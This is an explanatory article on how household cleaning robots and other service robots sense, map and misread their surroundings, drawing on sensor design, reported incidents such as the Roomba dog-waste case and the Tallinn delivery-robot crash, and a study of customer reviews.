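# Why household cleaning robots misread situations and make messes, and what that says about larger autonomous systems

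## How a robot vacuum senses a room and chooses its path

A robot vacuum is a small battery-powered machine that drives itself around a home and picks up dirt, usually with nobody watching. The first to sell in large numbers was the Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched in September 2002 for $199. Makers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums for $3.89 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $493 each, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported by 박 (2026) in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*. The newer machines mop, climb over door sills and empty their own bins. They also still jam on cables, bump into mirrors and smear things they should have left alone, mostly because of how they sense a room and what their designers could afford to build in.

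### Factory floors and living rooms

In *iRobot Roomba*, an early review, Garfinkel (2002) pointed out that car plants in Detroit had used robots for four decades by the time the Roomba appeared. Factories came first largely because engineers can arrange a factory around the robot. A typical robot cell is a structured setting, where a fence keeps people out, clamps hold each part in the same position, and the lighting never changes. An unstructured setting, such as a living room with a dog in it, is one that nobody has arranged for the robot, where objects, people and animals appear and move unpredictably.

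The same sensor reading can mean different things in a factory and a home. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a safety system for factory robots that projects a line of laser light along a boundary and raises an alert whenever something breaks the line. This first stage doesn't need to identify the object, because nothing should be there. Later stages estimate the object's height and use a camera to distinguish, for example, a hand from a pair of scissors. A robot vacuum would never finish a room if it raised an alert at every object on the floor. It has to drive right up to most objects while staying well away from a few.

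### The sensors and their blind spots

A robot vacuum's oldest sensor is its bumper. *Obstacle Avoidance* (Lanctot, 2025), a guide to the tests at the review site RTINGS.com, describes it as a movable front section that triggers a switch when a heavy object pushes it in. The bumper works in any light, but it detects an obstacle only after the robot has hit it, and a sock, a cable or a puddle may not resist enough to trigger the switch.

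Cliff sensors keep the robot from falling down stairs. They shine infrared light at the floor, and if little comes back, the program treats the spot as a drop and turns the robot around. Black carpet absorbs infrared, so it can trigger the same response. Ecovacs' *Will my DEEBOT work on dark or black surface?* (2020) warns that the company's robots may mistake a dark floor for a stair and move away from it, and that no adjustment will correct this. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* describes the problem as common to all robot vacuums with infrared sensors and suggests fencing off the dark area in the app. Mistaking a dark floor for a stair is a false alarm. A designer could make the sensor accept weaker reflections, but the robot would then sometimes miss a real staircase, and that missed detection is a much more serious error.

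Many Roombas also carry short-range light sensors that slow the robot before it touches anything. These sensors work less well on very dark surfaces and on objects less than 50 mm wide, according to iRobot's *Why is my Roomba® Bumping into Obstacles Harder than Before?* Many chair legs are thinner than that. When the sensors miss an obstacle, the robot usually just bumps into it harder.

Lidar measures distance with laser light. In the common design, a turret on top of the robot sweeps a beam around the room and records the distance to whatever reflects it at each angle. Such sensors were once far too expensive for a household product. *A Low-Cost Laser Distance Sensor* (Konolige, Augenbraun and colleagues, 2008) described one that cost under $30 to build. It measured distances of up to 6 m to within 3 cm, and took one reading per degree while turning ten times a second. The vacuum maker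 Neato used it, and IEEE Spectrum's *Neato BotVac Connected* noted that nearly all autonomous cars had the same fundamental technology spinning on their roofs.

At a distance of 3 m, lidar readings one degree apart land about 5 cm apart, so the robot can miss a thin chair leg until it gets closer. This kind of lidar misses more vertically, because it measures only one flat slice of the room at the height of the turret and can't detect a sock lying below it. A lidar that scans in three dimensions can still miss objects on the floor. On the floor-cleaning machine in *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020), the chassis blocked the top-mounted lidar's view of the floor just ahead. Depth cameras aimed at the floor covered that area and detected objects as small as 2 cm within 1.3 m.

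Mirrors can make a robot vacuum's laser sensor record objects in the wrong place. The beam bounces off the glass, hits a sofa elsewhere in the room and returns by the same route. The sensor measures only direction and distance, so it places the sofa behind the mirror, as *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) explains. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which concerns lidar on cars, adds that a large reflected object produces a coherent phantom whose points enter the system as ordinary readings. In a vacuum's map, the phantom can look like another room, and *Household Adaptability* (Jakab, 2025) reports that some vacuums then collide with the mirror. Some newer models use a camera to override these laser readings.

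Clear glass often lets the beam through, so the pane is missing from the map. Adding it back is difficult because a method that fills in glass can also add walls that don't exist, which block doorways. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires a correct map to mark every small cube of space that contains glass as occupied and to leave every cube that contains no surface free. Its system, which combines lidar with a camera, covered 82% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes, while earlier methods given the same type of camera image covered at most 61% and produced far more false obstacles. The system ran on a research robot, not a household vacuum.

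Vacuums rely on structured light and cameras to detect small objects on the floor. A structured-light sensor projects a known pattern, photographs it, and computes the shape of the surfaces ahead from how they distort the pattern. *Development of an Autonomous Sanding Robot with Structured-Light Technology* (2019) lists the ability to work in complete darkness among the method's advantages. An ordinary camera needs light, so some vacuums carry a lamp.

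Flat objects are hard to detect for every sensor that measures distance. A sock raises the measured surface by a few millimetres, and telling that from noise takes high accuracy and precise calibration. *Mobility Enhancement for Elderly* (2014) makes this point about range sensors in general. A colour camera often picks out the same sock easily, unless the sock matches the carpet. Lanctot's list of awkward objects also includes a charging cord, which is thin, and a stainless steel pet bowl, whose shiny, sloping sides make it hard to detect.

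### Building a map while moving

A distance reading is of little use unless the robot knows its own position. It can estimate this roughly by counting wheel turns, but the errors accumulate. In tests of *Haris* (2024), a parking-assistance robot built on an iRobot base, the lidar was highly accurate but the wheel data was not, most likely because the cheap sensors missed some movements, such as rotations.

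The standard way for a robot vacuum to track its position while mapping a room is simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The program estimates from the wheels how far the robot has moved, corrects that estimate by shifting it until the latest scan fits the existing map, and adds the scan to the map. Because the position estimate and the map depend on each other, a bad map leads to a bad position estimate, which makes the map worse.

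In many systems the map is an occupancy grid: a floor plan cut into small squares, each with a probability that something stands there. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how repeated observations push each probability up or down. Suppose a single reading of "occupied" justifies a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. A second independent reading multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. A third brings it to 0.93. (Programs store the logarithm of the odds, so that they can add instead of multiplying.)

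The arithmetic assumes that the errors in each reading are independent. Random noise roughly fits that assumption, so repetition averages it out. A mirror, however, causes the same error in every scan. The beam appears to pass through the glass, which counts as further evidence that the mirror's square is empty. With the same illustrative numbers and ten scans a second, the probability of an obstacle there falls from 0.5 to 0.07 in under a third of a second. The result is a misperception, meaning a wrong internal record of the surroundings that the machine then acts on, and in this case more data makes it worse.

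Some robots build their map from camera images. According to CIO's *iRobot's new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi*, the 2015 Roomba 980 pointed a low-resolution camera at the horizon and used patterns of light and dark, such as windows and table edges, as landmarks. It also used proximity sensors, so it could still navigate when something blocked the camera's view. MIT Technology Review gave the example of a cat riding on top of the robot.

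Navigation can also fail after the robot has built its map. Redkina (2026) reports in *Почему робот-пылесос хаотично движется* that experts at Roskachestvo, the Russian quality agency, blame dirty sensors, moved furniture, mirrors and picking up the robot mid-run. Roboticists call the last case the kidnapped robot problem, in which the robot has a good map but cannot determine its position on it. In *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate of recovery from a single scan by about 27 percentage points over the best competing method, so the problem was still far from trivial.

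### Covering the floor on a budget

With a map, the robot can plan its path. One classical method is to divide the free floor into simple areas and cover each in back-and-forth lines. In an unfamiliar room, the robot plans as it goes, marking squares of floor as free, occupied or unknown, and as covered or not. *Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 works, finds that dividing the floor into areas works well in simple, structured spaces but may work less well among dense obstacles. Rules based only on the neighbouring squares need little computing, but can lead the robot into dead ends or leave patches uncovered.

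The first Roomba had no map. Its co-inventor Jones (2020) explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* that around 2000, a system for sensing position would have added over $1,000 to the cost. So the robot moved more or less at random. In his simplified account, two routines controlled it. "Cruise" drove it forward without using any sensors. "Escape" responded to the two bumper switches, spinning the robot right after a hit on the left and left after a hit on the right. If both routines sent commands at once, Escape had priority. The body was round so that the robot could always turn on the spot to get free.

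In IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*, Jones recalled that the Roomba's program grew from perhaps half a dozen behaviours to more than 50 as the team worked through cases such as meeting a wall while backing away from a stair. Cost also limited the sensors on his later robot Tertill, which weeds gardens. "Fancy sensors cost real money," he said of its design, adding that customers won't pay for robots that use them.

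Power was just as limited. An ordinary vacuum draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied the Roomba's battery in about a minute, and a bigger battery would have cost more and kept the robot from fitting under furniture. Jones's team instead used a carpet-sweeper brush and gave the suction motor three watts. They also kept the bin small, partly so the robot wouldn't waste energy carrying dirt.

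By Garfinkel's count, the designers gave the robot three layers of protection against falling down stairs: the infrared sensors, a check for a sudden change in the current to a wheel motor, and ten anti-skid plates underneath. It had no comparable protection against socks and cords. His review unit sucked up his daughter's headband and stopped until he pulled it out by hand.

Twenty-four years later, the budget is larger but the constraints are similar. Davis (2026), in *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models*, reported that iRobot, now under the Chinese company Picea, announced Roombas in September at $900 and $1,200. *Enabling Tidying Tasks in Robotic Vacuum Cleaners*, a Samsung paper by Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), still lists the fixed footprint, low chassis, battery and cost of parts as limits on any new function. Large AI models could identify almost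 anything on a floor, but running one constantly takes too much computing power. *VLM-Vac*, by Mirjalili, Krawez and colleagues (2024), tested such a model on a vacuum-like robot, but ran it on a separate workstation with two high-end graphics cards and trained a small model to take over most of the work.

A robot vacuum also has no supervisor. Factory staff can walk over to a stopped machine, but a robot vacuum is sold to work while its owner is out or asleep, so a mistake can continue for an hour.

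### From detection to recognition

Obstacle detection means registering that something is there, while obstacle recognition means assigning it to a class, such as sock, cable or pet waste. A bumper or a simple lidar can only detect obstacles. Recognition usually requires a camera and a trained model, which gives each classification a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A robot that detects objects without recognizing them has to keep the same distance from all of them, and no single distance works well. Jones argues that a cleaning robot must touch the obstacles in its workspace, because otherwise it leaves a dirty ring around each one. Lanctot argues that a robot should never touch pet waste. But a robot that stayed as far from shoes as from pet waste would miss large areas of floor. Recognizing objects lets it clean right up to a shoe and still avoid pet waste.

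How finely a robot needs to classify objects depends on its job. Mirjalili and colleagues use two classes, "suck" and "avoid". The Samsung prototype, which pushes objects aside with folding plates, sorts them only as rigid, deformable or low-profile. Roborock (2026) advertises a flagship that recognises over 300 types of object. The same announcement lists "misjudging obstacles" among the problems the industry has yet to solve.

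### One cleaning run, and three ways it can go wrong

Suppose a robot with a lidar turret, a camera, a bumper and cliff sensors is cleaning a flat it has mapped before. It leaves its dock and matches its first scan against the stored map. It follows the walls of the living room, then covers the middle in parallel lines. Somebody has moved the dining chairs since yesterday, so the program marks the map squares they used to occupy as free and steers the robot between the chair legs. The robot brushes past an object that the camera model labels a shoe, but leaves a wide gap around one labelled a cable, missing a strip of dust. At a black rug, the cliff sensors register almost no reflection, so the robot turns away and leaves the rug dirty. When the battery runs low, the robot drives back through squares marked free to the dock, which recharges it and may also empty its bin.

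A cleaning run can fail because the robot never senses an object. For example, a flat sock lies below the laser's scanning plane, and a mirror makes the laser detect a room that isn't there. The remedy is a better sensor or a second sensor of a different kind.

The robot can also sense an object and misclassify it. With the black rug, the sensor correctly measures a weak reflection, but the program classifies it as stairs. Small objects seen by a camera are a subtler case. When Mirjalili and colleagues grouped floor images by visual features alone, the floor pattern dominated. The method put rings, crumbs and pet waste in the same group, though a vacuum needs to treat them very differently. Better training data might help here where a sharper camera might not.

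A robot can also classify an object correctly but have no suitable rule for it. Jakab's test room contains several objects that could cause this problem. A coat rack's steeply rising legs can act as a ramp and lift the drive wheels off the floor. A sled-base chair stands on a low bar that some vacuums climb and others get stuck on. A rug needs cleaning, but its tassels wind around the brush. Identifying the rug correctly would not prevent this unless someone had also thought of tassels and written or trained a response.

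These failures can look identical from the outside, so it is hard to tell from a photograph of a ruined carpet what went wrong. They also share a weakness in how the robot detects trouble. Jones said his weeding robot will drive into a rut and detect a problem only when it stops moving. Cords and headbands eventually stop a vacuum, but dog waste is too soft to trigger the bumper switch or stop the wheels, so a robot that fails to recognise it will keep cleaning.

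## Incidents reported from homes and public places

The fullest account of a robot vacuum running over dog waste is an August 2016 Facebook post by Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas. Newton had a year-old puppy and a Roomba set to clean the house at 1:30 every morning. *Getting a Robot Vacuum for the Holidays?* (Frake, 2016) reprints his post in full.

### The night in Little Rock

Newton estimated that Evie soiled the living-room rug between midnight and 1:30 a.m. She had never done it before, and he thought it happened because the family forgot to let her out before bed. Everyone was asleep, so nobody cancelled the robot's cleaning run.

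At 1:30 the Roomba set off as usual. Newton's post gives its price, $400, but not its model, so we can only infer which sensors it had. Roombas of those years had at least a bumper, which soft waste doesn't trigger, and cliff sensors, which respond only to a missing floor. KitGuru wrote at the time that the Roomba wasn't very good at spotting obstacles that don't impede its motion. A more expensive model would probably have done no better, since the camera on the Roomba 980, launched the year before, was used to find landmarks for navigation, not to recognise objects on the floor. The robot almost certainly treated the soiled patch as ordinary floor, which makes this a missed detection.

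The robot could also detect when it hit a furniture leg or when a wheel or brush jammed. But the waste didn't jam anything, at least not at first, and the furniture was in its usual place. Every reading the robot could take was consistent with a normal night, so it continued its route.

That route did most of the damage. The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* (2016) described how the rotating brushes sprayed the waste about. The wheels, which have a checkered tread for grip, printed it across the house in trails 25 feet (about 7.6 m) long. A cleaning robot has to reach as much of the floor as it can and work right up against the furniture, so Newton found waste on the rugs, the carpets, the furniture legs and his son's toy boxes. A robot that covered less of the floor, or got stuck early, would have spread less of it.

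At about three o'clock, Newton's son climbed into his parents' bed smelling of dog waste. Newton went into the living room, felt grit on the floor, and saw the robot in the middle of it, caked in brown, with a green light glowing "like everything's okay". The light presumably indicated the robot's own condition, such as its battery charge. The mess was a side effect, a change to the house that the robot's goal neither required nor penalised, and nothing in the robot was set up to measure it.

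Newton cleaned until six in the morning and threw the rug away. He left the Roomba to soak in the bathtub with its battery still inside, and it never worked again, even after he scrubbed the circuit board with a toothbrush and dried it in the oven. Shorter retellings can leave out that the bath broke the robot. The shop replaced it under a lifetime warranty.

Nobody watched the robot do this or read its memory afterwards. The reconstruction relies on the cleaning schedule, the tread marks, the state of the robot, and Newton's hand-drawn map of the trail, which NBC New York mentions. That is good evidence for this failure, but it would be much weaker for a robot with a camera and a trained model, where the same trail could mean that the camera missed the waste or that the model misclassified it as something harmless.

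### "We see this a lot"

A similar incident happened earlier, in 2013, to the man who writes Worms & Germs Blog, which covers infections that people can catch from animals. He came home to hear that the dog had defecated on the floor and that the mess was everywhere. He first suspected diarrhoea, then thought of the Roomba, which he wrote had spread the mess over the entire floor.

His clean-up was far easier than Newton's, mostly because of luck and the layout of his house. He picked up the larger pieces and mopped a couple of times with an ordinary household cleaner, reasoning that physically removing the debris gets rid of most of the germs. He wrote that he would have disinfected more thoroughly if a baby had been crawling about. His Roomba couldn't detect the waste any better than Newton's could, but he had set it, for other reasons, to clean only part of the house. That limit contained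 the mess, and that part of the house had no carpet.

When Newton's story spread, the Guardian asked iRobot about it. "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," a spokesman replied, according to Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes*. He said the company generally advised people not to schedule the vacuum if they had dogs that might make such a mess, and that its engineers knew of the problem but he couldn't say they had a solution yet. This admission is unusual evidence because a manufacturer has every reason to call a failure rare. But iRobot gave no figure, so "a lot" could mean dozens of calls a year or thousands.

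Another owner, a neuroscientist called Becca, told the Guardian that the same thing had happened to her between five and ten times in two years. Once, she said, the robot left a big asterisk on the floor because it kept zigzagging over the spot to clean it. If she was right about the reason, the robot had detected dirt and treated it like dust. iRobot's co-founder Colin Angle recalled in Apartment Therapy's *Good News* that the company tried pressure and odour sensors before it turned to cameras that recognise waste.

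### Hair on the floor and an open door

A robot vacuum can also fail to detect a person. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that Mrs. Ryu, a 52-year-old in Changwon, South Korea, lay down on the floor for a nap in early 2015 while her robot vacuum was running. The vacuum began to suck in her hair. She woke in pain, couldn't switch it off and called the emergency services. Firefighters had to use proper equipment to take it apart. She lost some hair but was otherwise unhurt.

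The robot probably used less judgement than CBS suggested when it wrote that the machine mistook her hair for dirt. Vacuums are built to pick up loose hair, and hair offers a bumper no resistance, so the brush and suction took in whatever lay in front of them. The robot had no way to detect that the hair was attached to someone. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a robot designed around homes where people sleep in beds could meet this situation regularly there. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built for and those it meets in use.

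Three reports of the case agree that a robot vacuum sucked in a sleeping woman's hair and that she needed rescuers to get free, but they differ on the details. CBS carried a photograph dated 3 February and placed the accident in the previous week, while TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) dated it to 3 January. CBS described the rescuers as four firefighters, and TimesLIVE described them as two paramedics. TimesLIVE also reported that the vacuum stopped about a minute after it caught her hair. This seems to conflict with Ryu's own statement that it "kept running", although a minute may well have felt very long. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first called the machine a Roomba, then added a correction after iRobot said it wasn't one of its models. Nobody seems to have examined why the vacuum didn't cut off sooner.

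In January 2022, one of the new robot vacuums at a Travelodge hotel in Cambridge, England, went out through the front entrance, and nobody noticed for 15 minutes. A cleaner found it under a hedge the next day. A staff member wrote in a post that the vacuums "normally sense the lip at the entrance and turn around" (quoted in Tidman, 2022, *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes Cambridge hotel*). According to Government Technology's *How did a Roomba manage to escape a hotel?*, it was unclear whether the sensors had failed to register the lip or something else had interfered, though a missed detection seems the obvious explanation.

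Another possible explanation is that the robot detected the doorway but mistook it for a different one. BGR's *10 Common Mistakes Robot Vacuum Owners Should Try To Avoid* warns that a vacuum can lose track of its stored landmarks when somebody rearranges the rooms, and may then drive out through an open door. It has no satellite positioning, so it has little to guide it back once outside. The Cambridge reports don't show which explanation is right.

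Less than three weeks after the story appeared, Travelodge (2022) announced that it had put 7,500 "RoboVac Buddies" into 579 hotels. Nothing indicates that anyone staged the escape, and a hotel worker could plausibly have joked about a lost vacuum. But the case deserves less weight than Newton's, where the witness lost a rug and a night's sleep, because the only witnesses here worked for a company that was about to publicise its robots.

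### A security robot on loose bricks

Robots in public places are bigger and usually belong to companies that keep records. This can make the cause of a failure easier to determine, though the company itself usually determines it.

On 17 July 2017, a security robot fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, a complex of shops, offices and homes in Washington, D.C. The robot, a Knightscope K5 nicknamed Steve, stood about five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds. Its job was to roll around the grounds collecting data for the guards. Its maker said the robot was still mapping the site when it went down some steps and into the water.

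Pakistan Today's *Robot that dived into Washington, D.C., fountain not victim of 'foul play'* reported that Knightscope based its explanation on the robot's "black box", video and tests. Stacy Dean Stephens, a company vice president, gave Robitzski the most precise version in *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*. According to Stephens, one wheel skidded on loose brick paving, and the program that should detect wheel slip missed the skid, which made the system for identifying drops "not suitable for that instance".

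Stephens didn't explain how the one led to the other. A likely link is the robot's record of its own position, which a skid makes inaccurate if the robot relies on counting wheel turns. If the program doesn't detect the skid, the recorded position will be wrong, and a correct warning about a step may come too late or refer to the wrong spot. On this reading, Steve misjudged its own position, and its sensors may have detected the steps perfectly well. An earlier explanation based only on poor eyesight would have led engineers to make the wrong repair.

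The finding is credible in that it is specific and technical and identifies a fault in the company's own software, but Knightscope was investigating itself. Three days after the fall, the company had issued a press release about "unauthorized and unscheduled submarine trials". IPVM's *Security Robots Are Just Entertainment 2017* (2017) took this response as a sign that such robots were there to amuse. The actual explanation followed about a week later.

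The fountain accident hurt nobody, but a year earlier, in July 2016, a K5 knocked down a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His mother told a local television station that it hit his head, that he fell face down and that it "did not stop". Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, adds that he was bruised and shaken. A cause was published for the fountain accident, but neither Robitzski nor Keating gives the robot's record of this collision. The robot may have failed to detect the child, or detected him and had no adequate rule for stopping.

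### A room assistant that answered snoring

The Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in 2015 as the world's first robot hotel. Each room had a doll-shaped assistant called Churi, which held simple conversations and adjusted the heating and lights on request. One guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, woke every few hours to hear it apologise for not catching his request and ask him to repeat it. By six in the morning he had worked out that his heavy snoring was setting it off (The Wall Street Journal, *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots*, 2019).

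Churi apparently mistook the snoring for a spoken request that it couldn't make out. It asked for the request to be repeated, which would have been sensible if someone had made one. The program had a way to respond when it was unsure what a person had said, but apparently none for when it was unsure whether anyone was speaking to it. Because a snorer goes on snoring, nothing in the exchange would lead it to stop asking.

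The guest worked out the cause by lying awake and noticing the pattern, and no engineer appears to have confirmed it. Other guests' reviews make it more believable. *Turndown Service* (Harper's Magazine, 2019) quotes lines from TripAdvisor in which Churi asks during the night whether somebody is talking to it and keeps going when told to be quiet. Ishikawa wasn't sure how to turn it off. Another guest, after arguing with the device, found that the room had no telephone because Churi was supposed to handle calls. The hotel removed Churi along with more than half of its 243 robots.

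### A red light in Tallinn

In the most consequential recent case, a Bolt-branded delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light at about six in the evening on 26 October 2026. A city bus braked sharply, hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine were injured, the municipal transport company told ERR News (*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*).

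Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said the robot crossed because it failed to interpret the signals. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports several possible contributors listed by the company's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. It was dark, and an illuminated billboard stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, which made them harder to tell apart. Aaviksoo also said the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it. A bus had to brake, however, so either the bus was still out of range when the robot set off or the robot failed to detect it too.

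One phrase in his account affects how to class the accident. In El Cronista's English version, the robot's light sensor did not work properly, which sounds like a broken part. The paper's Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, has *sensibilidad lumínica* (light sensitivity), which could equally mean that a working camera performed badly when facing a bright sign at night. Aaviksoo's remarks to the Estonian broadcaster ERR support the second meaning. He said in *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi* that the corrections would mainly be to software, which would be an odd way to fix a failed component.

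He also said that the robots generally drive themselves, and that office staff take over in some situations but can't watch several thousand machines constantly. A remote driver's mistake is therefore unlikely here, but possible. The company's internal inquiry was still under way when he spoke, and he promised to share the result with the public and the police.

The two sides disagree about what the robot did next. The transport company complained that it left before the police came. Starship says it waited for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team so that it could be moved off the road. Headlines about a robot "fleeing the scene" imply a motive, but the dispute is about how long the robot waited. The injury count is also less certain than it looks. No one said yes when the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and the bus went back into service. A passenger complained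 about their health later.

The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes the case as established by press reporting, with no regulator's or court's document yet attached. The best available explanation is therefore a provisional one from the manufacturer. It can be checked by putting a robot at the same junction after dark. Starship has meanwhile routed its robots around the junction.

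### Broken glass in Chicago

In late March 2026 a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago's West Town and shattered a panel. Video showed it travelling almost halfway past the shelter before it suddenly veered into the glass, according to Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters*. It stood still for a few moments, then backed away. (Popular Science dates the crash to Monday 23 March; the owner of the security footage told The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* that it was Sunday.)

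Laser sensors are known to miss clear glass, which could explain why the robot drove into the pane but not why it turned towards it. It may have been swerving around a real or falsely detected obstacle, or correcting a wrong estimate of its position. Serve said that it was investigating and would pay for the repair, but gave no cause.

A day or two later, a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, crashed through a second shelter in the Old Town district. This crash cannot yet be counted as a misperception because a person may have been steering. International Business Times' *Counting the Collisions*, a careless article in other respects, describes Coco's robots as remotely piloted, while Popular Science calls them autonomous. Coco stated only that the root cause had nothing to do with geolocation, which ruled out a popular theory blaming a new navigation system trained on images from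 *Pokémon Go* players.

Other widely shared clips are easier to rule out as misreadings. Several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement around the start of September 2026. The company told ABC7 that a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). A guest at the Henn na Hotel recalled that about half of the dancing robots in the lobby seemed broken or in need of charging, which is a maintenance problem.

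In Arizona, a delivery robot drove into an armed police operation and stayed until it was over, even though officers told it to leave. They had to change their plan for entering a house. Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, citing the website Futurism, reports that the robot's owners maintained it had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting safely. If that is right, its perception may have been adequate. Stopping is a good fallback for most trouble on a pavement, but it was a poor one in front of a house that armed officers were trying to enter.

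### From a good story to a rate

One careful report is enough to establish that a failure can happen, such as a robot vacuum spreading dog waste through a house, which a designer before 2013 might have considered far-fetched. The better reports also show how the failure unfolds. Newton's account connects the soft obstacle, the tread of the wheels and the long unattended run, and each suggests a different remedy: a sensor that recognises waste, a wheel that sheds it, or a schedule for hours when somebody is awake.

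These reports tell us much less about how often such incidents happen, because people pass on the cases that make them laugh. In BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way*, Newton's wife says he wrote his post to amuse and warn his friends and family. People had shared it more than 326,000 times by the time KTVU published *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*. The photograph of Steve in the fountain circulated with a joke about being promised flying cars and getting suicidal robots instead. BGR even mentions viral fame as a consolation for owners whose vacuum gets out. People have no comparable incentive to report a robot that leaves a strip of dust beside a skirting board, however often it happens, or one that steers around a puddle and leaves nothing to photograph.

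Adding more stories doesn't cure this. A register compiled from news reports inherits whatever the newspapers selected, and 326,000 shares are still one incident.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of runs. The chance of a dog-waste mess on any one run is the chance that there is waste on the floor when the robot starts, multiplied by the chance that the robot then runs over it. The second chance must be high for a vacuum that covers most of the floor and can't detect waste, and the Newton case helps to explain why. The chance of waste being there depends on the dog. Becca's five to ten incidents in two years would come to about one run in 70 to 150 if her robot ran every night, while Newton reported a single incident with a puppy that had never soiled the rug before, yet their robots could have been equally unable to detect waste. A newspaper looking for owners with this problem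 was also more likely to find Becca than someone whose elderly dog had never had an accident.

Companies sometimes report total deliveries, which gives incident counts some context. After the West Town crash, Serve told CBS News that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident" (*Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*). The organiser of a petition against the robots told the same station that he had received reports of hundreds of incidents. Both claims could be true, because Serve evidently did not count a smashed bus shelter as serious, and the organiser was collecting safety and access complaints from people who had sought out his petition.

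Coco's figure is more exact. The company said the Old Town crash was the first time in more than a million miles that one of its robots had hit "a structure like this". If that means one crash in exactly a million miles, and such crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000, a range of more than 200 to 1. The category also leaves out collisions with people, bicycles and kerbs, and the company chose it after the crash.

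## What owners report: customer reviews and household studies

News stories don't show how many robot vacuums work without trouble. Customer reviews are more useful here because people also review machines they like. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2022) studied 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots, 8,306 of them about robot vacuums. They collected the reviews between November 2018 and April 2020.

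### What the customers described

Two annotators marked the failures that customers described in the reviews, and a third person settled disagreements. This produced a list of 119 recurring failures, which the researchers sorted into twelve types and three categories: technical, interaction and service. The first two categories come from an earlier scheme of Honig's, which *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024) summarises. In that scheme, a technical failure results from a hardware or software error, and an interaction failure results from uncertainty in dealing with people, other machines or the surroundings. Service covers what comes with the robot, such as customer support.

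Customers described at least one failure in 45% of all the reviews and in 43% of those about vacuums. From these rounded figures, the rate for the other robots works out to roughly 54%. Of the reviews with a failure, 74% described a technical one, which comes to a third of all reviews. Two of the twelve types, "task completion" (the robot didn't do its job) and "robustness and resilience" (it didn't last), were common and lowered star ratings the most. BGR's *4 Robot Vacuum Brands That Users Recommend You Steer Clear Of*, a much more casual roundup of reviews from June 2026, suggests that reliability is still the biggest deal breaker for many owners.

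Customers also described failures in 24% of the five-star reviews, so anyone who read only the angry reviews would miss many failures.

The researchers also built a language model that predicts whether a review describes a failure and, if so, which type. A manufacturer could use it to classify far more reviews than two people can read, but the results would still depend on customers' accounts, which are not always accurate.

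### Where a smeared carpet fits in

Honig and colleagues list "spreads dirt", one of the 119 failures, under task completion. They list "eating" household items, falling downstairs and damaging floors under safety. Grouping failures by their consequence for the customer is sensible for a designer who wants to know what annoys people, but the scheme has no category for misperception. A vacuum that drives through dog waste and one whose brush flicks crumbs across the kitchen could both count as spreading dirt, although only the first must have misread something.

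A complaint about a swallowed sock is just as ambiguous, because the customer finds the sock wound around the brush whether the robot never sensed it, misclassified it or had no rule for avoiding it. A customer whose vacuum won't clean a black rug can complain that the rug is still dirty, but may never learn that the cliff sensors registered it as a stair.

Agreement between the two annotators shows only that they understood a review in the same way. The cause is still a layperson's guess, if the customer offered one at all. Misperceptions are therefore probably scattered across several of the twelve types, mixed with dead batteries and broken wheels. The 74% figure doesn't measure how often robots misread a room, and nobody could work that out from these reviews without the robots' own sensor records.

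### Damage that hardly costs a star

Safety failures were rare in the reviews and barely affected the ratings, even though falling downstairs seems like a worse failure than leaving dust in a corner. This is probably because the robots are small and slow. They can scratch a floor or suck up a child's toy, but they seldom injure anyone, and the damage is often cheap to fix. A fall may also happen only once before the owner blocks off the stairs, whereas poor cleaning annoys the owner on every run.

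The sample contains few safety failures, so even a real effect on star ratings would be hard to detect. Star ratings also reflect whether the whole product was worth the money. Someone whose robot has cleaned well for three months and ruined one rug may reasonably give it four stars, even if the rug was a serious loss.

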